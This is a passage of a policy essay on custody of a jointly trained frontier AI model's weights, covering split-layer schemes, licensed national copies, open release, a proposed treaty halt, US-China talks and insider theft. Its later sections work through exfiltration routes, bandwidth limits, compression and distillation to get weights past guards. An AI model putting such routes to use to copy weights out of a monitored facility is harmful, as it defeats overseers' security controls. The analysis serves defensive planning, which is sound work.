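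*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by continually changing the blocks. Suppose one block ends with a weight of 6 and the next begins with a weight of 5, so that together they multiply by 30. The first partner doubles its weight to 12 and the second halves its own to 2.5, which still gives 30. Later the first multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides its own by 5, giving 60 and 0.5. A thief who took the 12 before this second change and the 0.5 after it would get 6 instead of 30. The real scheme uses random matrices instead of the multipliers 2 and 5, and the partners discard them after use.

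With a change every 30 seconds, a model of one billion parameters ran about 3% slower. Training smaller models took 1.6% longer. Long and colleagues also simulated a theft by combining layers taken at different times and retraining the result. Restoring it to a set level of quality took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model to that level from scratch. That is a large share, but it falls short of the standard in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which introduced the idea and required extraction to cost more than training from scratch.

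The experiments simulated all the participants on a single machine, and the scheme's security assumes that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers. Forethought would put half of them in the United States. Imagine a model in 40 blocks, with ten running copies of each, placed at random so that every copy has an even chance of being on American soil. The chance that the United States has at least one copy of every block at the same moment is

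(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96.

With a matching set of blocks, it would have nothing to stitch.

The partners would therefore have to assign the blocks deliberately and keep some of them out of the United States. The computation for each token would then have to cross borders. A circuit of all nine founders is roughly 40,000 kilometres, and light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each token would take at least a fifth of a second. The resulting limit of five tokens a second is slow but usable. Long and colleagues cite an earlier scattered system that reached six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

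Dividing the weights into blocks among the founders can't reproduce the all-or-nothing secrecy of a split key, where five shares are useless if six are required. If each of the nine founders holds one block, any founder can stop the model, and eight founders together already have most of it. Letting any six founders run the model while any five lack part of it takes 126 blocks, one for each possible group of four founders and held only by that group. Any six founders then have every block between them, but any five are missing exactly one, which they could probably retrain at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

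It is also unclear how well the random changes would stand up to a determined state. Das and colleagues mention a recent attack that recovered weights from a different defence, based on shuffling. That attack is a reason to want years of hostile testing before trusting this scheme.

Long and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can inspect a model whose weights are never in one place. Safety testers often want to look inside a model as well as question it, and several partners may have joined the project for such tests. To allow these tests, the founders would have to assemble the weights on one machine, and whoever controlled it could copy them.

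## Every partner gets a copy

The founders could give every partner the whole model, which none of them has when they split the keys or the layers. Once training ended, the facility would send each partner a readable copy of the weights, and each would run the model on its own machines.

More writers sympathise with this policy than openly argue for it. Belfield lists it as the second of his two options and doesn't choose between them. In their November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues assume that a partnership of mid-sized powers will license its models, but only "for illustrative purposes", and they leave the decision to the founders. Even a decision to license wouldn't settle who holds the weights, because a licence might come with a copy of them or with an account on a central server. Abecassis and colleagues do expect the members' own companies to adapt the joint model for their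 markets, which would be easier with a copy of the weights.

### What a partner gains

A state with its own copy still has the model even if an ally cuts off access. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on how mid-sized powers might build their own frontier AI, describes the weekend in June when the US government shut down Fable 5, then the leading American model. The government was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls as the strongest tool available at short notice. In Leicht's account, it did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Notice periods and refunds may restrain a host that weighs the consequences of breaking a promise to its partners, but they do little if the host isn't thinking about its partners.

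A local copy would have kept running that weekend, but it would not have given its owner the next model or replacements for worn-out chips. Leicht thinks the United States could block chip exports very easily. A partner with the weights can still fall behind, but over years rather than overnight.

Copies also prevent any one state from having sole control. In the forum discussion of Forethought's Intelsat paper, a reader objected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this might be reason enough to drop the idea. Someone replied that some forms of diffusion "might be actively good, for reducing concentration of power". If only the host can run the model freely, it can use the model for espionage or military planning without telling anyone, and the others have nothing comparable to respond with. Letting nine states run it means none has that advantage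 over the rest. The person who replied did not go as far as proposing full copies. They also suggested limited membership, strict security rules and dividing the model into encrypted chunks, which is similar to Forethought's later plan.

Partners with identical copies of the weights would still have unequal power, because running a model takes chips. Abecassis and colleagues measure computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The United States could therefore run nearly fourteen times as many copies of the model as the other six together.

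Power could also become more concentrated inside a partner state. A government with its own copy can use it to watch or manipulate its citizens without a foreign custodian seeing the queries. Belfield argues for a joint project partly because he expects adversaries to fear a surprise attack from it less, since a single leader would find it hard to win over the allies in secret. This argument counts against his second option, because a leader with a separate copy would not need to win them over.

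Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. A ninth of that is about $2.3 billion, and a parliament that has voted such a sum may expect more than user access to the model. The same cost analysis suggests that states could train the model together and each pay for their own inference. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so states save money by sharing it, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country.

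Local running is faster, but for most purposes the difference is small. Sydney is about 16,000 kilometres from Virginia, so at the speed of light in optical fibre a query and its answer spend at least

2 × 16,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.16 seconds

on the way. Someone reading a long answer would hardly notice. A program that consults the model a thousand times in succession would lose nearly three minutes, and a robot might not be able to wait at all.

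Keeping data at home probably matters more. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a private firm can switch suppliers, but citizens cannot opt out of their country's tax, health and education services. If those services depend on a foreign model, citizens cannot keep their records away from it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* advises mid-sized powers to concentrate on uses where jurisdiction, security and control matter more than cost. A ministry would also most want the model on its own premises for those uses.

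### Belfield's licensed holders

Under Belfield's proposal, the facility would send the weights only to the licensed companies or agencies, which would serve other users in their country through an interface. In effect, each country would have its own central custodian. A hospital in Seoul, for example, would send its queries to a Korean licensee instead of an American data centre.

After training a model on the newest chips, the joint project could sell or transfer those chips to the licensed holders of the weights while it bought the next generation. Even a partner with no chip industry would then have the hardware to run its copy, and the project would know where the chips had gone.

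An International AI Agency, which Belfield models on the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could oversee the facility, the transfer of the weights, and the licensed holders. Its inspectors would watch for holders passing the weights on or fine-tuning them in dangerous ways.

Belfield makes this conditional on "a sufficiently secure information system", which would be hard to achieve. RAND rates the protection of weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but resisting a determined state takes SL4 or SL5. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3. A central facility would have to reach the upper levels at one site, with American security agencies in charge. With nine partners, as in Forethought's plan, the licensed holders would have to reach them at nine or more sites, under nine governments. Some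 of those governments have much smaller security services and might not welcome American guards.

### Reactor fuel and model files

Belfield compares the facility to a plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The comparison fails for theft, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. It has other weaknesses concerning what happens after delivery.

Model weights do not wear out, so a licensed holder that expels its inspectors can keep answering queries with the same file indefinitely, and the project can only refuse it later models. A supplier of reactor fuel has more leverage because a reactor typically needs a fresh load every year or two. If the supplier suspects cheating, it can withhold the next delivery, and the power station eventually has to shut down.

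Reactor fuel is also of little direct use in a weapon. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium that contains 3–5% of the isotope uranium-235, whereas a bomb typically needs about 90%, and enriching it that far takes a plant that is expensive and hard to hide. The nearest equivalent barrier in a model is its training to refuse dangerous requests, which a holder can undo far more cheaply. A thief can also copy a stolen model file for every buyer who asks, which is impossible with a load of fuel.

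Inspectors would do better to keep accounts of computing, because they can count chips. Suppose a holder has 1,000 registered chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of full speed. In a day they perform about 3.46 × 10²² operations. With a trillion-parameter model, at 2 × 10¹² operations a token, the holder should produce

3.46 × 10²² ÷ (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 billion tokens a day.

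If its logs show only 12 billion, the inspectors can ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

Such accounts could reveal heavy undeclared use of the model. They would be much less likely to reveal fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, which would take under 2% of one day's computing, or copying the file, which takes almost none. A second copy running on unregistered chips would not appear in the accounts. Belfield separately proposes a registry of advanced chips, with random audits and a unique identifier for each chip. Licensed holding would depend on that registry at least as much as on visits to the licensees.

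Belfield also notes a resemblance to President Eisenhower's proposal for an international bank to hold fissile material. The proposal eventually became the IAEA, which instead inspects material that states keep. In that case, at least, governments were more willing to accept inspection than to give up custody.

### Does sharing spread the capability?

If nine partners receive the weights, each government can run a frontier model without anyone's permission, as the arrangement intends. The partners presumably trust one another when they sign the agreement, but the weights may outlast those governments. Leicht worries that the United States would try to break up a rival coalition by luring members away, perhaps by offering one of them data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. A member that changed sides could take its copy with it.

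Leaks would then add holders whom nobody chose. The sum that gave 18% a year for ten guarded sites works for holders too. If each has an independent 3% chance of losing the weights in any year, again an invented figure, the chance that at least one of nine does so within a year is

1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.24, or 24%,

and within three years it is

1 − 0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

Belfield's plan allows more than one licensed holder per country. If each of nine countries had three, there would be 27 holders, and the 56% risk would then arise within one year.

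| Number of holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9% |
| 9 | 24% | 56% |
| 27 | 56% | 92% |

The holders' risks would not be independent, because they would probably run the same software on the same chips, and one flaw could expose all of them. For a given risk at each site, this lowers the chance of any leak, because leaks would tend to happen together. If all nine holders always failed at once, the yearly chance of a leak would be 3% instead of 24%. But a shared design also gives thieves more reason to study it and more places to try what they have learned, so the risk at each site might well rise above 3%.

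Nor would the holders be equally careful. If eight of them each had a yearly risk of 1% and the ninth had a risk of 15%, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.85 ≈ 0.22, or 22%,

and the ninth would account for most of it. Thieves can choose their target and would look for that holder. The project would gain more from refusing to send weights to a holder below a set standard than from adding guards at its best sites. The harm from a leak would also depend on how soon newer models overtook the stolen one.

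### Publishing the weights

The partners could also let anyone download the weights, which would leave nothing to steal. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is trying to combine open publication with pooled training. Its Project Tapestry, launched in April 2026, aims to build a "shared open source base foundation model" that participants can adapt into their own versions. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who advises the project, gives a political reason in a later AI Alliance statement: "No single company or country should determine who can build on it".

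The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, an account of a planning meeting in Paris in May, explains the method. Each participating site receives a copy of the base model at the start and trains it further on local data. The site keeps the data but can send back the resulting changes to the weights. The project reviews and merges these changes, sends out the improved model, and repeats the cycle.

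Other joint projects may also give every partner a copy of the weights. An article from Uppsala University (2026), citing a RAND report, predicts that distributed training, which spreads a training run over separate sites, will make it easier for states to pool computing power. If states use Tapestry's method, they will have handed out the weights before anyone has tested the finished model. To avoid that, they would need something like the divided layers that Long and colleagues propose, which have not been tested among real rivals.

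Tapestry's designers want participants to have copies of the weights. Christopher Nguyễn, its chief architect, calls the principle "anti-capture". He told the Paris meeting that you can't join and then "have things yanked from you" because somebody else changed their strategy. He wants the technical design to prevent this, since policies can change.

According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the project's main page, four sites in India, Australia and the United States completed the first tests by 1 September 2026, exchanging weights but no training data. When the sites merged their changes half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. An Indian site with more computing power finished before its Australian peer and took in only a couple of that peer's updates. When a site dropped off the network, its peer kept training with the latest version it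 had. A partner that feared being cut off would welcome this, but it also means that a partner disconnected for breaking the rules would keep the model.

Tapestry is still far from the frontier. It plans to build a small model of its own by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than summer 2027, if it has enough computing power, data and money by then. Governments are interested nonetheless. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reports that India's government-backed BharatGen ran one of the two experiments with Monash University in Australia, and that Vietnam intends to work with the project on a national model. Tapestry lists performance, sovereignty and an advantage in data as its goals, but not mutual restraint. This fits Uppsala University's warning that a multinational partnership does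 not put safety first by default.

Training data kept at home may not all stay private, either. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* reports that Dean Wampler, who helps lead the design, thinks one of the hard problems is preventing the shared model from memorising private data. If the model does memorise some, publishing its weights also publishes that data.

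Open publication has a more basic drawback for a facility meant to restrain a race, because states outside the agreement would get the model free and have less reason to pay for it or accept limits on their own training. A rival with more chips might even use the model more than the partners who built it. Abecassis and colleagues also expect national security agencies to press for an end to open releases once open models approach the abilities that already lead companies to guard their best closed ones. A joint facility at the frontier would be making such models, and its members' own agencies would probably object to publishing them.

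### Would copies discourage rival projects?

The forum reply on the Intelsat paper also defends sharing on the grounds that countries inside a joint project no longer have an incentive to develop frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it. If that is right, nine guarded copies could be safer than one custodian holding the only copy while an excluded ally runs its own laboratory.

There is some evidence that exclusion encourages rivals. Belfield argued in 2024 that allies shut out of an American project could build their own by combining the chip industries of the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thought the €100 billion that the European Commission was reportedly considering for AI research over five to seven years could form the core of such a project. He considered this very much a second-best choice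 for the allies.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Leicht estimated that a rival project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He says his essay can be read either as a plan or as proof that a rival project would never work, and he still thinks secure access deals and other ties to American AI are better. Von der Leyen complained of restricted access at the summit that launched EFAI. In both cases, the states involved lacked a dependable supply, which supports giving partners something they can rely on but does not show that they need the weights.

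Open-weight models are a rough test of whether having a copy removes the wish to build another model, and they suggest that it doesn't. Anyone can download them, yet seven EU states are funding EFAI. LeCun complains on Tapestry's main page that "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." Tapestry plans to start from an existing open-weight model and develop base models owned by the consortium later, according to its technical site, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, so published weights would give a new project a head start.

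The test is rough because published models tend to trail the best closed ones, and members of a joint facility would help shape the model as well as receive it. But a partner that left with the facility's latest weights would start its own project closer to the frontier than Tapestry can. Leicht would discourage members from leaving his coalition by making them forfeit their contributions, and that threat would be less of a deterrent to a member that already had the model.

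## No custody arrangement can hold between rivals

The founders in Forethought's plan are allies, as are the partners in Belfield's. Some writers think the United States and China could not safely share a set of weights under any custody rule, but they disagree about what should happen instead. Belfield wants the allies to train the model and exclude China, while the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, wants nobody to train it.

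Belfield worries that a rival inside the project would steal the weights, while MIRI's team thinks that nobody yet knows how to control the most capable models, so their weights would be dangerous whoever held them, even if perfectly guarded.

### Allies inside, rivals outside

Rivals have built large machines together before, including the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, but Belfield thinks the military uses of frontier AI make this much harder to repeat. Membership would also raise the risk of leaks by giving China a legitimate reason to send engineers to the site. The Manhattan Project leaked badly even without Soviet staff.

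Belfield would offer China inspection without membership. The allies could give China some of what they tell one another about each training run, along with redacted risk assessments and test results. He thinks the facility could become the main site for monitoring AI, much as the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear arsenals under the START treaties. The cost of the shared facility should also reassure China, as it does the partners, that nobody has a secret one of similar size.

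China would learn from this notice what the allies were training, but little about what they meant to do with it. A government that learns its rival will have a much stronger model by June may not be reassured. Belfield himself expects a state that cannot win the race to accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten coercion, which could include espionage, cyberattacks, blockades or even military strikes. Excluding China would take away its easiest route to the weights but give it more reason to try the others.

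Excluding China would also not limit what it trains at home. For that, Belfield relies on his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, under which the allies would withhold the most advanced chips from states outside the inspection system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lends this some support. It accepts that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead.

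The size of that lead depends on whether one measures chips or models. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. The gap between models seems much smaller. In late 2025 MIRI's team estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint facility with a six-month lead could use all of it on one extra round of safety testing.

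Belfield expects a joint project to have a clearer lead than an American project would, because the allies would pool their chip industries and researchers. But he wrote in September 2024, a few months before the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how close to the frontier a developer could get with limited chips. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the United States did not move to restrict their remote access to AI chips until November 2026.

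### Not training the model at all

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the MIRI team's alternative as a draft treaty with commentary. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align such a system with human values. If they are right, the parties running a joint facility would lose control of such a system, just as a single developer would.

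The United States and China would lead the treaty and form its first Executive Council, on which either could block a decision. Even if the two countries cannot share a model, they could still enforce a ban together, because inspectors need to find chips and check how they are being used, and neither side has to give the other its weights. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could still leak sensitive information.

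The limits depend on the number of operations used in training:

| Operations | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would cap new models at the same low figure that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC, but without MAGIC's exemption for a single joint site. They argue that this caution is justified because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

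People could go on using existing models. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This is a good defence against secret training. An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years, to reach the ceiling.

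The chip limit offers much less protection against the use of a stolen model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000, so a thief could run it on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring. The thief could also fine-tune it, since training on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, well below the lowest threshold.

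In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the halt should come before anyone trains a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running. Once such a model existed, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. By June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper were describing in The Wire China serious cybersecurity risks from Mythos, a closed model made by Anthropic, and noting that open-weight models had consistently trailed closed ones by only a few months. People may disagree about whether such hacking ability counts as catastrophic, but governments that signed such a treaty now would probably have to control how some existing models run.

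Treaty members would also have to deal with countries that refused to sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, a halt by the United States and China would last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Members would deny AI chips to outsiders and impose sanctions on anyone working towards superintelligence, and if that failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. Scher and colleagues think one unauthorised superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to stop every attempt to build one.

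Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limits as well. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹,

which is below the threshold for monitoring. For this reason they would also ban research that advances frontier AI, and enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

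A supporter of the allied project could reply that policing researchers worldwide is much harder than excluding one country from a facility. The allies already share intelligence and weapons programmes, whereas the halt needs the United States and China to cooperate first. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up in stages. They would answer that an allied project might win the race and still produce a system its owners could not control.

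They do not permanently rule out a joint facility. Their possible conditions for lifting the ban include years of success in alignment research and "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". The project's members would then have to decide who holds the weights, perhaps decades from now.

### Confining the weights so that a rival can check

Somebody has to monitor inference if China is to believe the allies' promises about how they use their model, or if a halt is to cover existing dangerous models. A single hidden copy would defeat such an arrangement, and Scher and Thiergart say inspectors would need to know about every running copy and make sure each one had the agreed safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons.

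The most promising solution they found is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained the model, or in a few such data centres, and to monitor them closely. They rate this as moderately feasible and guess that it would take one to five years to develop. Companies already have reasons to prevent their weights from leaking, but this scheme would also require them to prevent copying by the host government. China would need to know that the American government had not taken a copy from an American data centre, and the United States would need the same assurance about China. Ordinary security can't provide that assurance if the people who run it could be making the copy.

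Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that countries work together on security at these sites and monitor it continuously. But a rival that knows a site's defences well enough to trust them also knows a good deal about how to get past them. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

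The alternatives Scher and Thiergart consider look weaker. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them, but a determined state might break into the chips. It could run one layer of the model at a monitored centre and the rest anywhere, so that no one could use the model without the centre. But outsiders could probably retrain the missing layer cheaply. Governments could also put tamper-resistant controls on nearly all the world's AI chips, so that they ran only approved models. Scher and Thiergart guess that this would take two to six years, and think the approach is probably infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware.

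Confinement would also affect which custody rule the allies choose. A central custodian with two or three sites might be able to show Chinese inspectors where every copy was. Belfield's second option, licensed holders, could mean opening 27 sites to inspection, and any of the governments could refuse. That option therefore fits badly with his hope of reassuring adversaries, at least about how the allies use the model.

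The guards also need to be in place before training ends. A company that has served a model from dozens of data centres can hardly prove that no stray copy exists, and nobody can confine a model whose weights have been published. Confinement would therefore work better for a joint facility's first model than for models that companies have already deployed.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

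On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the talks the next day, but called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The announcements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise discussions of risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions model weights or a joint facility. The Washington summit ended that week without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

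Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do this without showing each other their weights.

Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement,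 and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump's position is unclear. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he told Fox News he and Xi would work together on reasonable AI rules. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", a description that would fit MIRI's treaty and perhaps Belfield's inspectorate.

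Press accounts up to late November give no sign that the dialogue has taken up custody of weights or joint training. The closest subject is the misuse of open-source AI tools by non-state groups. Before the dialogue began, American media reported that the leaders would discuss it at their May summit in Beijing, though neither government confirmed this. Loke and Casper, in The Wire China, propose a technical working group on open-weight models, which could develop shared standards for the riskiest ones. Researchers in either country can already download and test these models, so the two governments could start there without settling who should hold the weights, taking each other's word or admitting each other's inspectors.

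## Can partners' own staff be stopped from taking the weights?

Belfield would keep China out of the joint facility partly because membership would give Chinese engineers a legitimate reason to visit the site. The allies' engineers would have the same reason, and a friendly government may still want its own copy of the weights. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning of this problem when discussing an international project on AI safety, in which experts from many countries would study models provided by leading companies. The experts would need access to the models to do useful work, but with that access they might illegally copy the weights, clone a model by training another on its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to build their own.

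Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing information into silos and limiting researchers' access to the models. Researchers who test a model's behaviour can work through an interface. Those who study its inner workings need the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. A joint training facility could rely less on these measures, because its staff would be making the newest model and some of them would have to handle its weights.

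### Engineers who answer to a partner state

An employee who steals from a company usually breaks the law of the country where they live and work. But at a joint facility, a partner state might order one of its own engineers to steal the weights, and could regard obeying as the engineer's duty.

The same government would probably have vouched for the engineer. Its vetting officers look for debts, lies and foreign loyalties, but an engineer who would obey its order to take the weights may have none of these. The order might also come years after the check, following an election or a quarrel among the partners. An engineer who wanted to refuse would have to consider what the government could do to their pension, their next job and their family.

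An engineer who stole the weights could fly home, and many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. International organisations also often give their staff immunity for official acts. Stealing the weights would hardly count as an official act, but a government could spend years disputing that.

RAND's study of how to protect model weights (2024) lists "candidate placement", which means getting an agent hired by the target, as a human intelligence technique. A partner state wouldn't need to do this, because the agreement would entitle it to send staff. RAND also recommends that developers vet their investors before claiming protection against most state operations, but at a joint facility the investors are the partner states themselves.

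### Routes to the weights

RAND sorts 38 ways of attacking a developer into nine categories. A partner has several main routes to the weights. Someone with permission to handle them could misuse that permission or carry the weights out on a storage device. The weights could also leave over a network, perhaps from a less well-guarded backup. A supplier could deliver equipment or software with a hidden weakness, and a colleague from another country could give in to bribes or threats.

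The supply route needs particular attention under Forethought's plan because Forethought chose four of the nine founders for their role in making advanced chips. Those founders' companies would supply the facility, and their governments might be able to pressure the companies.

Strong protection on one route to the weights does not make up for weak protection on another. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many of the attacks available to states, but they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

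### Five levels of protection

RAND's scale ranks protection by the attackers it is likely to defeat. Each level adds to the measures of the level below. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for multiple independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually defeat | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Not set |
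| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, but not insiders | Not set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

An engineer working for a partner state combines two of these threats. SL3 should usually stop an employee who acts alone, but this engineer would have an intelligence service to plan the theft and supply the equipment. The facility would probably need SL4 to resist a partner's routine spying. It would need SL5 if the partner were one of the most capable states and made the weights a priority.

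At SL4, staff undergo occasional integrity tests, and the organisation runs an advanced programme to spot insider threats. Nobody may bring a personal device near the machines that store the weights. Guards and electronic systems monitor the building and log every entry. The storage is isolated and shielded against eavesdropping. The security team can overrule colleagues who object that these measures are inconvenient.

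SL5 is much stricter. Anyone who approaches the weights is supervised, and the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is in production use. The site inspects devices rigorously and disables most means of communication in hardware. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material receive personal protection. If the isolated system breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if users are waiting. RAND also asks for protection equal to that of the most secret American intelligence, so the partners would have to agree whose secrecy rules applied and who could grant security clearances to whom.

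These rules need not cover everyone. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says in the 2025 AI Frontiers commentary *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. With nine founders, a limit of 27 would allow three people each. Working in shifts, those three could keep one person on duty at all times, but none of them could take a day off.

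It is hard to say how close today's companies are to these standards. Belfield's statement that none had reached SL3 dates from September 2024, and RAND wrote in the same year that SL5 was "currently not possible". More recently, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts for *AI Security Priorities* (2026). They write that governments and AI companies have yet to adopt systematic, sustainable security practices. Their ten most important tasks include confidential computing, which RAND expects at SL4, and a secure weight module, which is similar to a device RAND wanted developed for SL5. The experts' high ranking of these tasks suggests that companies had not finished them.

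Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and could profit from a pessimistic assessment. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for this bias. Companies' security has probably improved since 2024, but nothing here suggests that any of them could keep out a determined state, let alone one with its own engineers on staff.

The scale is a matter of judgement. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

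### How fast the file can leave

One of the SL4 measures is a limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND wants the hardware to enforce it, since an insider might be able to change a software setting. The model of one trillion parameters used as an example earlier takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, copying it out would take

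1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

At 1 megabit a second it would take

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

Guards have plenty of time to notice a theft that takes six months, and the partners may have trained a better model by the time it is finished, whereas a theft that takes half an hour may be over before anyone investigates the alarm.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave a site. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do normal work great harm. Both sides have a point, because the right limit depends on what the site does. A site that only trains models needs to send out little more than reports and test results, so 1 megabit a second might be enough.

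A site that answers queries needs much more outgoing bandwidth. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could produce at most 5 million tokens a second, and at about 4 bytes per token of English text, the answers alone could fill 160 megabits a second. At that speed, a thief could copy out the weights in 28 hours. The thief would have to hide the file among real answers, and if it took up only 1% of the traffic, copying it would take about 116 days, but the guards would have to notice that 1%. This is a good reason to separate training from public service and to keep the newest model at the training site until the partners have agreed to release it.

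A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also gives less protection if the thief compresses the weights first. At four bits per parameter, the same model takes up half a terabyte, which a thief could send out in 46 days at 1 megabit a second, though compression may make the model somewhat less capable.

The limit also doesn't prevent cloning, which needs only the model's answers. A billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes and would pass through the same narrow connection in nine hours. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek used this method, called distillation, to build its R1 model. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model's weights just by sending it queries. The facility would have to limit and monitor queries to prevent either attack.

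### What earlier insiders did

No joint facility exists yet, so there are no cases of a state sending an engineer to steal weights from one. But insiders have taken secrets from a wartime alliance, a nuclear consortium and two AI companies. There is no good evidence that a partner state ordered any of these thefts, so they are more useful for studying access and detection than for judging the risk of an ally ordering a theft.

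Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic bomb research in 1941. He soon began passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain sent him to the United States in late 1943 to work on the Manhattan Project. The Americans relied on British vetting, although MI5, Britain's security service, had received reports that he was a communist. From August 1944 he worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, with wide access to the bomb's design. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before its first test.

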